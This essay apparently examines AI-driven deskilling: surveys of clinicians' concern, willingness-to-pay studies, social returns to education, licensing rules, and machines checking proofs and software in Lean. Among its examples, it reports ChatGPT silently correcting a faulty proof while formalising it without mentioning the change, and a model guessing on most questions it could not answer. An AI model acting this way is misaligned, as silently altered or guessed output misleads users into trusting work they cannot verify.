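In March 2026 the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients in the United States for Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). Asked "How concerned are you about deskilling?", 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses said they were concerned. The samples are small enough that the difference between the two professions could be due to chance. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*, the report defines deskilling as overreliance that reduces both skill and the ability to identify poor recommendations. This definition combines two things that the experiments treat separately. Wolters Kluwer also has a commercial interest in concern about deskilling, because it sells UpToDate, one of the databases that clinicians use to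 check AI answers.

Other surveys find similar levels of concern. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* reports that 88% of doctors were at least mildly worried about losing skill, though that is a low bar. 70% were very or somewhat concerned about current medical students and residents, so many doctors also worry about never-skilling, where trainees don't develop the skill in the first place.

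None of these figures measures how much people would pay to keep a skill, since a doctor who would pay $20 a year and one who would pay $20,000 can both answer "concerned". Over the year before the Ipsos survey, the share of doctors using AI at work at least once a week rose from 38% to 74%. Some of them may fear deskilling but think the time saved is worth more.

The question also doesn't specify whose skill is at risk. In the same survey, 68% of patients were concerned about deskilling. Since patients have no clinical skill of their own to lose, they must be worried about other people's. This is the closest the survey comes to measuring the external benefit.

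Asking people to rank their worries gets slightly closer to a valuation, because moving one risk up the list moves another down, but it still doesn't require them to give anything up. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI survey insights* (2026), healthcare providers and administrators ranked eight risks of AI, and every group put patient safety first by a wide margin.

The best-known survey outside medicine is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. It collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers recruited online. For each example, workers reported whether they had thought critically and whether six mental activities, such as analysing and evaluating, had taken more or less effort than without AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more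 confidence in themselves reported more.

The workers reported their effort during a task and took no test of what they could do afterwards. Some may also have put in little effort because the task was trivial. Their reasons show more directly how much they value skill. Some thought critically because they wanted to develop their skills, while others lacked time or didn't see checking as part of their job. So at least some workers value the practice but have too little time for it.

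### What giving up AI would cost

Economists have priced AI more successfully than skill. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 US users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a hypothetical payment, set at random between $1 and $500. Half would have accepted about $11. The mean was much higher, at $124.50, because a minority valued AI very highly and 12% refused even $500. Eight months earlier, the mean was $98.

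The researchers acknowledge that their estimate leaves out any loss or gain of expertise. Losing skill can also push the estimate up. Suppose a translator needs two hours for a job with AI and six without it, so AI saves four hours. If the translator's unaided skill then declines until the same job takes nine hours without AI, AI saves seven. The translator is no better off and has become more dependent on AI, but would now demand more money to give it up. Better models and lost skill could therefore both explain part of the rise from $98 to $124.50.

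*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* describes a puzzle experiment in which the price of AI help was set at random. Participants with cheap help asked for it more often than those with expensive help. Between the first phase and the last, participants' rate of reward rose by 1.32 with cheap help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.95 with no help. This is weak evidence that people practise less as AI gets cheaper and learn less as a result, because chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between cheap help and no help about one time in ten. The experiment also doesn't show whether participants knew that using the help might mean learning less.

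### Do people foresee the effect on their own learning?

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested this directly. Their students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, either with or without AI. A week later everyone took a ten-question test unaided, and those who had been allowed AI scored 3.9 percentage points higher. The students then estimated how many questions they had got right and how many they would have got right in the other group. From these answers Contractor and Reyes worked out the effect that each group expected:

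| Group | Expected effect on own score | Expected effect on others' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Studied without AI | +25.5 points | +14.2 points |
| Allowed to use AI | +3.0 points | +11.2 points |

Students without AI expected a gain of 25.5 points, more than six times the measured gain. Some may have imagined having AI during the test, which would make their estimate reasonable. Students who had been allowed AI came very close to the measured gain, though partly by luck, since the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 8 points. They still greatly overestimated how much other people would gain.

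So experience seems to make people's beliefs about themselves more accurate. But AI helped the average student in this trial, so most students had a benefit to foresee, not a loss. The students with the most to lose were those who had AI write for them. Graders rated their essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but when they had to write unaided a week later, that lead was gone. Only about six students used AI purely in this way, so the result is only suggestive, but it shows how students could honestly misjudge what AI does for them, because they see the better essay immediately and notice the missing knowledge only when they have to work without AI.

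Knowledge at Wharton describes a trial in which chess-club members practised with an AI tutor. Those who could ask for help whenever they wanted learned less than those who got only automatic tips at times set by the system. The members who could ask for help may have misjudged how much was good for them, or they may have known and preferred an easier game.

People can also misjudge effects that are much easier to notice than a slow loss of skill. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Becker and colleagues in which experienced programmers expected AI to speed them up by 24% and afterwards believed it had sped them up by about 20%, when it had actually slowed them down by 19%. The programmers used tools from early 2025, and today's may well save time. But programmers who can't tell whether AI sped up their work are unlikely to notice a skill fading over several years.

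### Paying to keep up with everyone else

The clearest evidence on competition comes from parents. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, asked roughly 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom for the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child's schoolwork. The family got the subscription if that price was higher than a randomly drawn bonus, and got the bonus otherwise. Parents do best under this procedure by naming their true value, so their answers are stronger evidence than a survey of worries.

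Parents named a price for each of several scenarios. The average price was about $11, or more than 60%, higher when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did. In a separate test where each parent saw only one scenario, the averages were $17.98 at 20% and $26.02 at 80%.

Some parents also read about the lower unaided exam marks in the Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on cognitive skills, and 57% of them said they would prefer that no student used it, compared with 44% of the others. But they were willing to pay just as much for the subscription as the others. This would be consistent with each parent fearing that their own child would fall behind, a reason given by about a fifth of those who supported a ban while letting their own child use AI.

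Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether parents were instead taking other families' use as a sign that the product was good. They told some parents that 80% of local teenagers used AI and others that 40% did. Those told the higher figure didn't rate the product any better or think AI skills any more important.

Another possible reason the warning had no effect on price is that nearly 93% of the teenagers had already been exposed to AI tools, so the parents were bidding for an upgrade. A parent who believed the warning might reasonably think that the harm was already happening and that the premium version would add little to it. Parents did offer less after a stronger warning that drew on a wider body of work, but they still offered more when more of their child's peers used AI.

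Competition also complicates estimates of what AI is worth. If each user would demand an extra $11 to give it up because everyone else has it, adding up those extra amounts makes society look richer although nobody has gained anything. People may also overestimate how many others use AI. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at an elite college, students guessed that about 65% of their peers regularly used it for schoolwork, which was too high. Publishing the true share would be a cheap way to slow adoption driven by competition, but it would also slow adoption where AI helps people learn.

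### How much other people's education is worth

Nobody has measured how much of the value of a person's unaided skill goes to other people. The closest measurements come from research on whether educated people make those around them more productive. In *How Large are the Social Returns to Education?*, Acemoglu and Angrist compared American states whose child labour and school attendance laws had kept some men in school longer. An extra year of schooling raised a man's own wages by about 7%, while an extra year in the state's average schooling raised everybody else's wages by less than 1% in most of their estimates, an effect they could not distinguish from zero.

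Moretti (2004), in *Estimating the Social Return to Higher Education*, compared American cities and found a much larger effect. When the share of college graduates in a city rose by one percentage point, wages rose by 1.9% for people who had not finished high school, 1.6% for those who had, and 0.4% for college graduates. We can roughly compare the two studies by converting Moretti's figures to years of schooling. Sending one more person in 100 through four years of college raises average schooling by 0.04 years, so even the smallest figure, 0.4%, comes to about 10% per year of average schooling. On that estimate, the private value of education is less than half of its social value, compared with at least seven-eighths on Acemoglu and Angrist's estimate.

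The two studies reach different results partly because they measure different kinds of education. Attendance laws affect teenagers who would otherwise have left school early, and keeping them in school may benefit their neighbours less than training another engineer would. Spillovers may also be local, which would make them easier to detect in a city than across a whole state.

Moretti's larger figures could also partly reflect something other than spillovers. Graduates move to booming cities, where wages are rising anyway. To address this, Moretti predicted each city's share of graduates from its earlier age structure and the presence of a nineteenth-century land-grant college, but a college could help a local economy in other ways. Less educated workers may also earn more because they have become scarcer relative to graduates, even without any spillover. Scarcity can't explain the gain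 to graduates, whose wages should have fallen as their numbers grew. But Ciccone and Peri (2006), in *Identifying Human-Capital Externalities*, held the mix of workers constant and found no significant spillover from average schooling in American cities.

This is a loose benchmark for verification capacity. The example worked from Meng's model, in which private value was about 95% of social value, is in line with Acemoglu and Angrist's result. But all these studies measure local wages. A published correction like Lundblad's helps people everywhere, so comparing cities would miss its benefit, and avoiding a rare disaster doesn't raise anyone's wages in a normal year. If anything, I expect wage data to understate the benefit of verification capacity.

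### Will scarce checkers become expensive enough?

The best argument against calling any of this a market failure is that scarcity corrects itself. As fewer people can find faults in AI output, those who still can will charge more, and the higher pay gives others a reason to learn. Similarly, in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders who pay for information gain more from it when fewer others do. A high effort elasticity causes collapse in the model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, but here it would help, because people would respond strongly to the higher pay.

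This probably works for skills that clients recognise, pay for and can wait for, but waiting is a problem when training takes a decade. Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, described how high salaries attract students who all graduate some years later and push salaries down again, which discourages the next group. Salaries would swing less if students looked further ahead, and Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that engineering students do respond to the careers they expect. But they can only respond to a shortage they see coming. If Lovett is right that cuts to junior posts in 2023 lead to a shortage of experts sometime after 2030, pay may stay flat through the years when training would help most. By the time it rises, some of the people who could have taught the beginners will have retired.

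Employers could train people ahead of the shortage, but they risk losing the people they train. Suppose training costs a firm 60 and makes a junior worth 100 more. If a competitor can see the skill and offers the full 100, the firm recovers none of the 60. The economist Gary Becker argued that juniors should pay for such training themselves by accepting lower wages, but Ide's novices can't do that once their wage reaches zero.

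Some firms do pay for training. *Why Do Firms Train?* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1998) argues that German firms fund apprenticeships because outside employers can't easily tell which workers are good. If competitors would offer only 30 of the 100, the firm keeps 70 and the training is worth its cost. Skill at checking may be especially hard for outsiders to see, because its results are mostly errors that were prevented. Firms would then be more willing to train checkers, but the checkers would receive only 30 of the 100, so people would have less financial reason to learn the skill on their own.

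Clients may also choose to pay for AI checking instead of human checking. In *Paying AI to Detect AI*, Fu and Hanaki (2025) had people estimate how much of a fake news article AI had written. Participants would pay more for help from an AI detector than for help from other people, although the detector was no more useful. People did better than the detector on articles by the newer of the study's two AI models. If clients prefer a machine even when it is no better, human checkers can become scarce without their fees rising.

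Higher pay does least to encourage work whose benefits no client buys. Suppose the fee for an hour of private auditing rises from 50 to 150. An auditor who spends an hour writing up a fault for the public still earns nothing for it, and now gives up 150 in fees. A shortage of auditors could therefore draw more people into auditing while reducing the number of public corrections. Reputation offsets this a little, since a good public correction advertises its author. But a market wage reflects only what clients pay for, so even a market that adjusted instantly would restore the private value of skill but not its value to the public.

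### Rules that make people practise

Some professions require their members to keep practising. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and they take regular tests in simulators. Because these requirements apply to everyone, no airline or pilot is at a competitive disadvantage for meeting them. In 2013 the US aviation regulator also urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after finding an increase in manual handling errors.

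It is less clear whether rules that count landings keep the right skills alive. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied the level of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even where they had practised little. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising instrument failures. Counting landings does nothing to maintain these skills, which are the ones closest to verification. The study did not test whether the rules had preserved the pilots' hand-flying, which may simply be hard to forget.

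Licensing examinations address never-skilling, since people can't enter the profession without showing some skill. Their record is mixed. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) used the dental records of new Air Force recruits and found that those from states with stricter licensing of dentists had no better teeth, although dental care there cost more. But *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found that fewer mothers died in childbirth after American states began to license midwives in the early twentieth century. A likely reason for the difference is that many midwives then had no formal training, whereas all the dentists had already passed some examination. If so, introducing a minimum standard does more good than raising an existing one. Strict licensing also keeps people out of the profession, which is a drawback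 if the aim is to have more people who can check knowledge.

An entry examination can't prevent people from losing skill later, so some medical boards make doctors retake one. Hayes and colleagues (2014) compared internists at four US veterans' hospitals who had to renew their certificates with older colleagues who held theirs for life, and found no significant difference on ten measures of primary care. This is evidence against the requirement, but only for routine care such as controlling blood pressure, which AI is also likely to be good at. The study could not show whether the doctors who had to renew would be better at noticing a rare mistake.

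Hospitals could copy the pilots' rule by switching off the AI for a few colonoscopies each month, but this would put some patients at risk. If the AI caused all of the improvement that inexperienced doctors showed while using it in the Norwegian trial, doctors would miss polyps in about eight more patients for every 100 practice examinations. Pilots avoid endangering passengers by practising how to handle failures in a simulator, and doctors could similarly practise on recorded examinations in which an expert has already marked every growth.

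## Cases in which machines do the checking

Machines now do much of the checking in mathematics and parts of software, and they have found errors that experts missed for years. Pilots, by contrast, practise in simulators because someone has to notice when the automation fails. Much of that practice would be unnecessary if a second machine could reliably detect these failures.

### How a proof checker works

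Most of the recent machine-checked results in mathematics use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. For example, a textbook proves in one line that two even numbers have an even sum: if $a=2m$ and $b=2n$, then $a+b=2(m+n)$. In Lean, the author states the theorem, including what "even" means, and justifies each step, here with the distributive law. A small piece of code called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If the author mistakenly writes $2mn$ instead of $2(m+n)$, the kernel rejects the proof.

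When a kernel checks a proof, nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. If an AI guesses wrongly, it gets an error message and wastes only computing time. No person decides whether to accept a step, so automation bias can't let a bad one through. The kernel applies fixed rules and isn't trained on data, so Catalini and colleagues' assumption that an AI checker shares the blind spots of the AI it checks doesn't apply here.

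Kernels can still have bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports one from the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the usual safeguard of checking the proof with several versions of the kernel, written in different programming languages, because the versions are unlikely to share a bug.

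A published Lean proof is about as close to a pure best-shot public good as knowledge gets, since one proof settles the question for everyone. Sceptics with enough computing power can rerun the check, and other people can build on the proof. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes how the startup Axiom Math used AI agents to turn the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into 16 million lines of Lean. Researchers in algebraic geometry previously had little machine-checked material to build on.

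The obstacle used to be the amount of work needed to write such proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that, before AI could help, it took 20 person-years for seL4, the core of an operating system, and six years for a single theorem in group theory.

### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

That theorem is one part of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The full proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, rewrote it as 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors this exposed were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but in 34 places the published argument needed more substantial changes.

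The worst problem was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. The theorem is true, but the proof relied on a false assertion (Cook, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, 2026). One of the counterexamples to that assertion is a group called PSL₂(49), according to a Chinese news article, Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). Axiom and the group theorists Lyons and Solomon repaired the gap by proving a new theorem based on Solomon's 1976 work.

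The false assertion had therefore stood for 40 years, much longer than the rounding fault on Stack Overflow. According to Huxiu, nobody had been able to read the whole proof. Specialists each knew a part and relied on others for the rest, which is how a best-shot good can go unsupplied even among experts. The AI agents had to go through all of the proof. The repair still drew on human expertise, some of it half a century old.

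Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how little human work such a check can now take. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and Wiles took a year to fix it. Claude wrote a Lean version of the corrected argument in 11 days, generating about six billion tokens (word fragments). People suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

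Mathematicians had already accepted Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so they learned nothing new about the theorem from the machine check. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to do the same job, makes this point himself. But he also expects the technique to find errors in the existing literature and reduce the work of referees.

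### Proofs about software

A proof can also be about a program, and it can cover every possible input at once. The usual way to look for crashes is fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Fuzzing can't try every input, because even an eight-byte input has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible values, and a computer that tried a million per second would need more than 500,000 years.

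Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that applied formal verification to 123 open-source libraries. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into precise mathematical statements and proved them, and Rocq, a separate proof checker, confirmed the results. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

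The work also uncovered bugs that years of testing had missed. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* mentions one in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, conditions a fuzzer would hardly ever test. Claude fixed bugs itself and wrote new proofs for the repaired code. The guarantees cover only the stated properties and input sizes, for single-threaded programs on one type of processor in a simulated Linux system.

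The faults a proof can catch depend mostly on which properties someone has stated. Lundblad's byte-count function gave a wrong answer but never crashed, so a proof that it can't crash would have succeeded without revealing the fault. To catch the fault, someone must first write down the rule for when the unit should change.

Anthropic has measured how much difference such a rule makes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule that it should follow. The model Claude Mythos 5 looked for them with and without being told the rule:

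| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when people supplied the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code | 11 | 20 |
| Writing an informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |

The model found almost everything once people had stated what the code was for, but missed about half when it had to infer the purpose from the code.

Newer models are better at finding bugs through code review alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of 21 bugs, while the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory accounts for some of this improvement, because the newer models could describe most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024 without seeing any code. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five.

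### Finding errors without a proof

An AI can also find an error and leave others to confirm it. HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which show who sent a message, and was designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had withstood two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview found while working with one researcher, in 60 hours and for about $100,000 in usage costs. The attack effectively halves the key strength, so a key that should take $2^{128}$ steps to break would take about $2^{64}$.

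Others can check this result because Anthropic released the code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the code recovers a key in under four hours on a large server, but only for HAWK's smaller version. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. No real system had used HAWK, so the correction came before the error could hurt anyone.

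The researcher contributed persistence and a sense of what was worth finding. Willison (2026) quotes some of the researcher's prompts in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, a blog post that borrows Anthropic's title. In one, the researcher complains that the models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try. In others, the researcher turns down easier targets because the results wouldn't be worth publishing.

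Most reported errors are harder to confirm than a broken key. When Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, outside security firms checked 1,752 of the bugs its model rated as serious. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that 90.6% were real, so about one in eleven was a false alarm.

That is a good record, but it wouldn't necessarily carry over to a tool that looks for errors in published papers, because the share of false alarms depends on how common errors are. Suppose a tool catches 80% of seriously flawed papers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones:

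| Flawed papers per 1,000 | Flawed papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 11% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 70% |

The tool is equally good in both rows. In the second row, an editor would have to check 135 papers to find 40 with real errors, and authors of sound papers would soon stop taking the flags seriously.

Mathematics has an advantage here because a counterexample, such as PSL₂(49), disproves a claim. Scientific American reports that systems from the startup Math, Inc. can detect and correct minor errors in mathematics papers, though many areas of mathematics still lack basic definitions in Lean. Settling a doubtful claim in a medical paper may require a new trial, and someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether the flagged problem justifies one.

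Finding an error also doesn't remove it. The many copies of the byte-count code posed this problem on a small scale. One month into Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source bugs it had disclosed to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the programme's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. AI is now also speeding up repairs. Techzine reports that companies used another Anthropic tool to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

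### Whether the statement is the right one

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, but not that the statement expresses what people meant. This second check is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement fits on one line and a program confirmed that it matched the version in Lean's public library.

It was much harder for Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Part of a prize problem is to prove that the theory exists in a strict mathematical sense, and in October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had done so. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists compared the Lean code with the problem and said they were satisfied, though they did not claim to fully understand the accompanying 1,147-page argument.

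Woit (2026), in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, disputes what the code establishes. The official description of the problem rules out a weak kind of existence proof unless the author also proves further properties of the theory, and Woit argues that OpenAI's result is of this kind. Both sides can accept every line of the Lean code, so only people who know the subject can decide between them.

The written explanation can be wrong even when the formal statement is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge-1$. The proof factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is negative at $x=0$. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without mentioning the change, and Lean's kernel accepted the result. Someone who saw only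 that the proof had passed would think the original argument was sound.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. In one place the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean proof needs five. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem. So the theorem holds, but mathematicians have to learn from the paper, and they can't assume that each step in it is correct.

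Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can faithfully translate every ambiguous mathematical text. This is a worst-case result, so people or AI can still compare a particular paper with its code. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to look for discrepancies, it pointed out the difference between four and five derivatives.

### Correct proofs that teach people little

In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the Navier–Stokes proof but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic found with Claude in November, is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. Someone who can't follow a proof can still use the theorem, but can't easily adapt the method to another problem or teach it to a student.

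Some AI results are easier to absorb. The Jacobian conjecture proposes that a map built from polynomials can be reversed if its derivatives meet a simple condition. An AI model found a counterexample in 2026. A mathematician can check such an example by computing one determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that this check is extremely quick but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the example. The check doesn't show why the counterexample works, so Tao's article tries to make sense of it for other mathematicians.

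People still do much of this work, which resembles Lundblad's article on the rounding fault. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that at Axiom, the AI produces the formal proof and mathematicians write the explanation. This may change soon. Woit reports that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of it.

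### Fields without a proof checker

Most medical, legal and historical claims have no formal statement that a machine could prove. A program can check whether a court case exists, but it can't prove that the case supports a lawyer's argument. Software partly shares this problem. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to specify how an application should behave before an AI can verify it, and that designers can't foresee everything users will do.

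A proof checker also helps to train AI. A model can try millions of proofs and learn from the ones that pass, but nobody can automatically mark millions of historical essays. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI is improving fastest where people can most easily check its work, and people's unaided skill will remain important for longest in fields where checking is harder.

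In those fields, a wrong guess doesn't produce an error message. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. If it could not correctly answer 30 out of 100 questions, it would give about 18 wrong answers and decline to answer the other 12. The firm's October figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%, or about one wrong answer in the same example, so frequent guessing is avoidable in such models.

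A second model can check the first, but models that learned from the same data may make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. But if half of each model's misses come from a gap in their shared training data, about 5.3% get past both, and adding more models with the same gap never brings the figure below 5%. A person who learned the subject in another way might catch some of the remaining errors.

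We don't know how large this shared part is in practice. Anthropic's bug tests show that its newer models have memorized many of the same published bugs, so they probably also share some gaps. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that one Claude agent approved and another caught. The first had argued that a certain case worked, while the second had computed that case. A different method can therefore help even when the model is the same.

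### What machines now supply

Of Meng's three functions, machines have gone furthest with scrutiny and have made a good start on correction:

| Field | Scrutinising AI output | Correcting shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics that Lean covers | Machines check the logic, and people judge whether the statement is the right one | Machines find errors and repair most of them, with experts' help on the hardest |
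| Software | Machines check any property that someone has specified, and find many other faults | Machines find faults faster than people can review and install the fixes |
| Medicine, law and history | People judge, with AI as an aid | People judge, with AI as an aid |

Machines contribute least to training the next generation of experts. AI tutors have helped people learn in some trials, but no one gets better at mathematics just because a proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof.

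In the first two fields, a decline in average skill would do less damage than Meng's model implies, because a proof checker works equally well regardless of the average person's skill. These fields still need some people who can tell whether a formal statement captures the real problem, but a small number may be enough, because their contribution is closer to a best-shot good. However, today's experts probably learned this skill largely by working through proofs and code themselves, and AI is taking over that work from the people who would succeed them.
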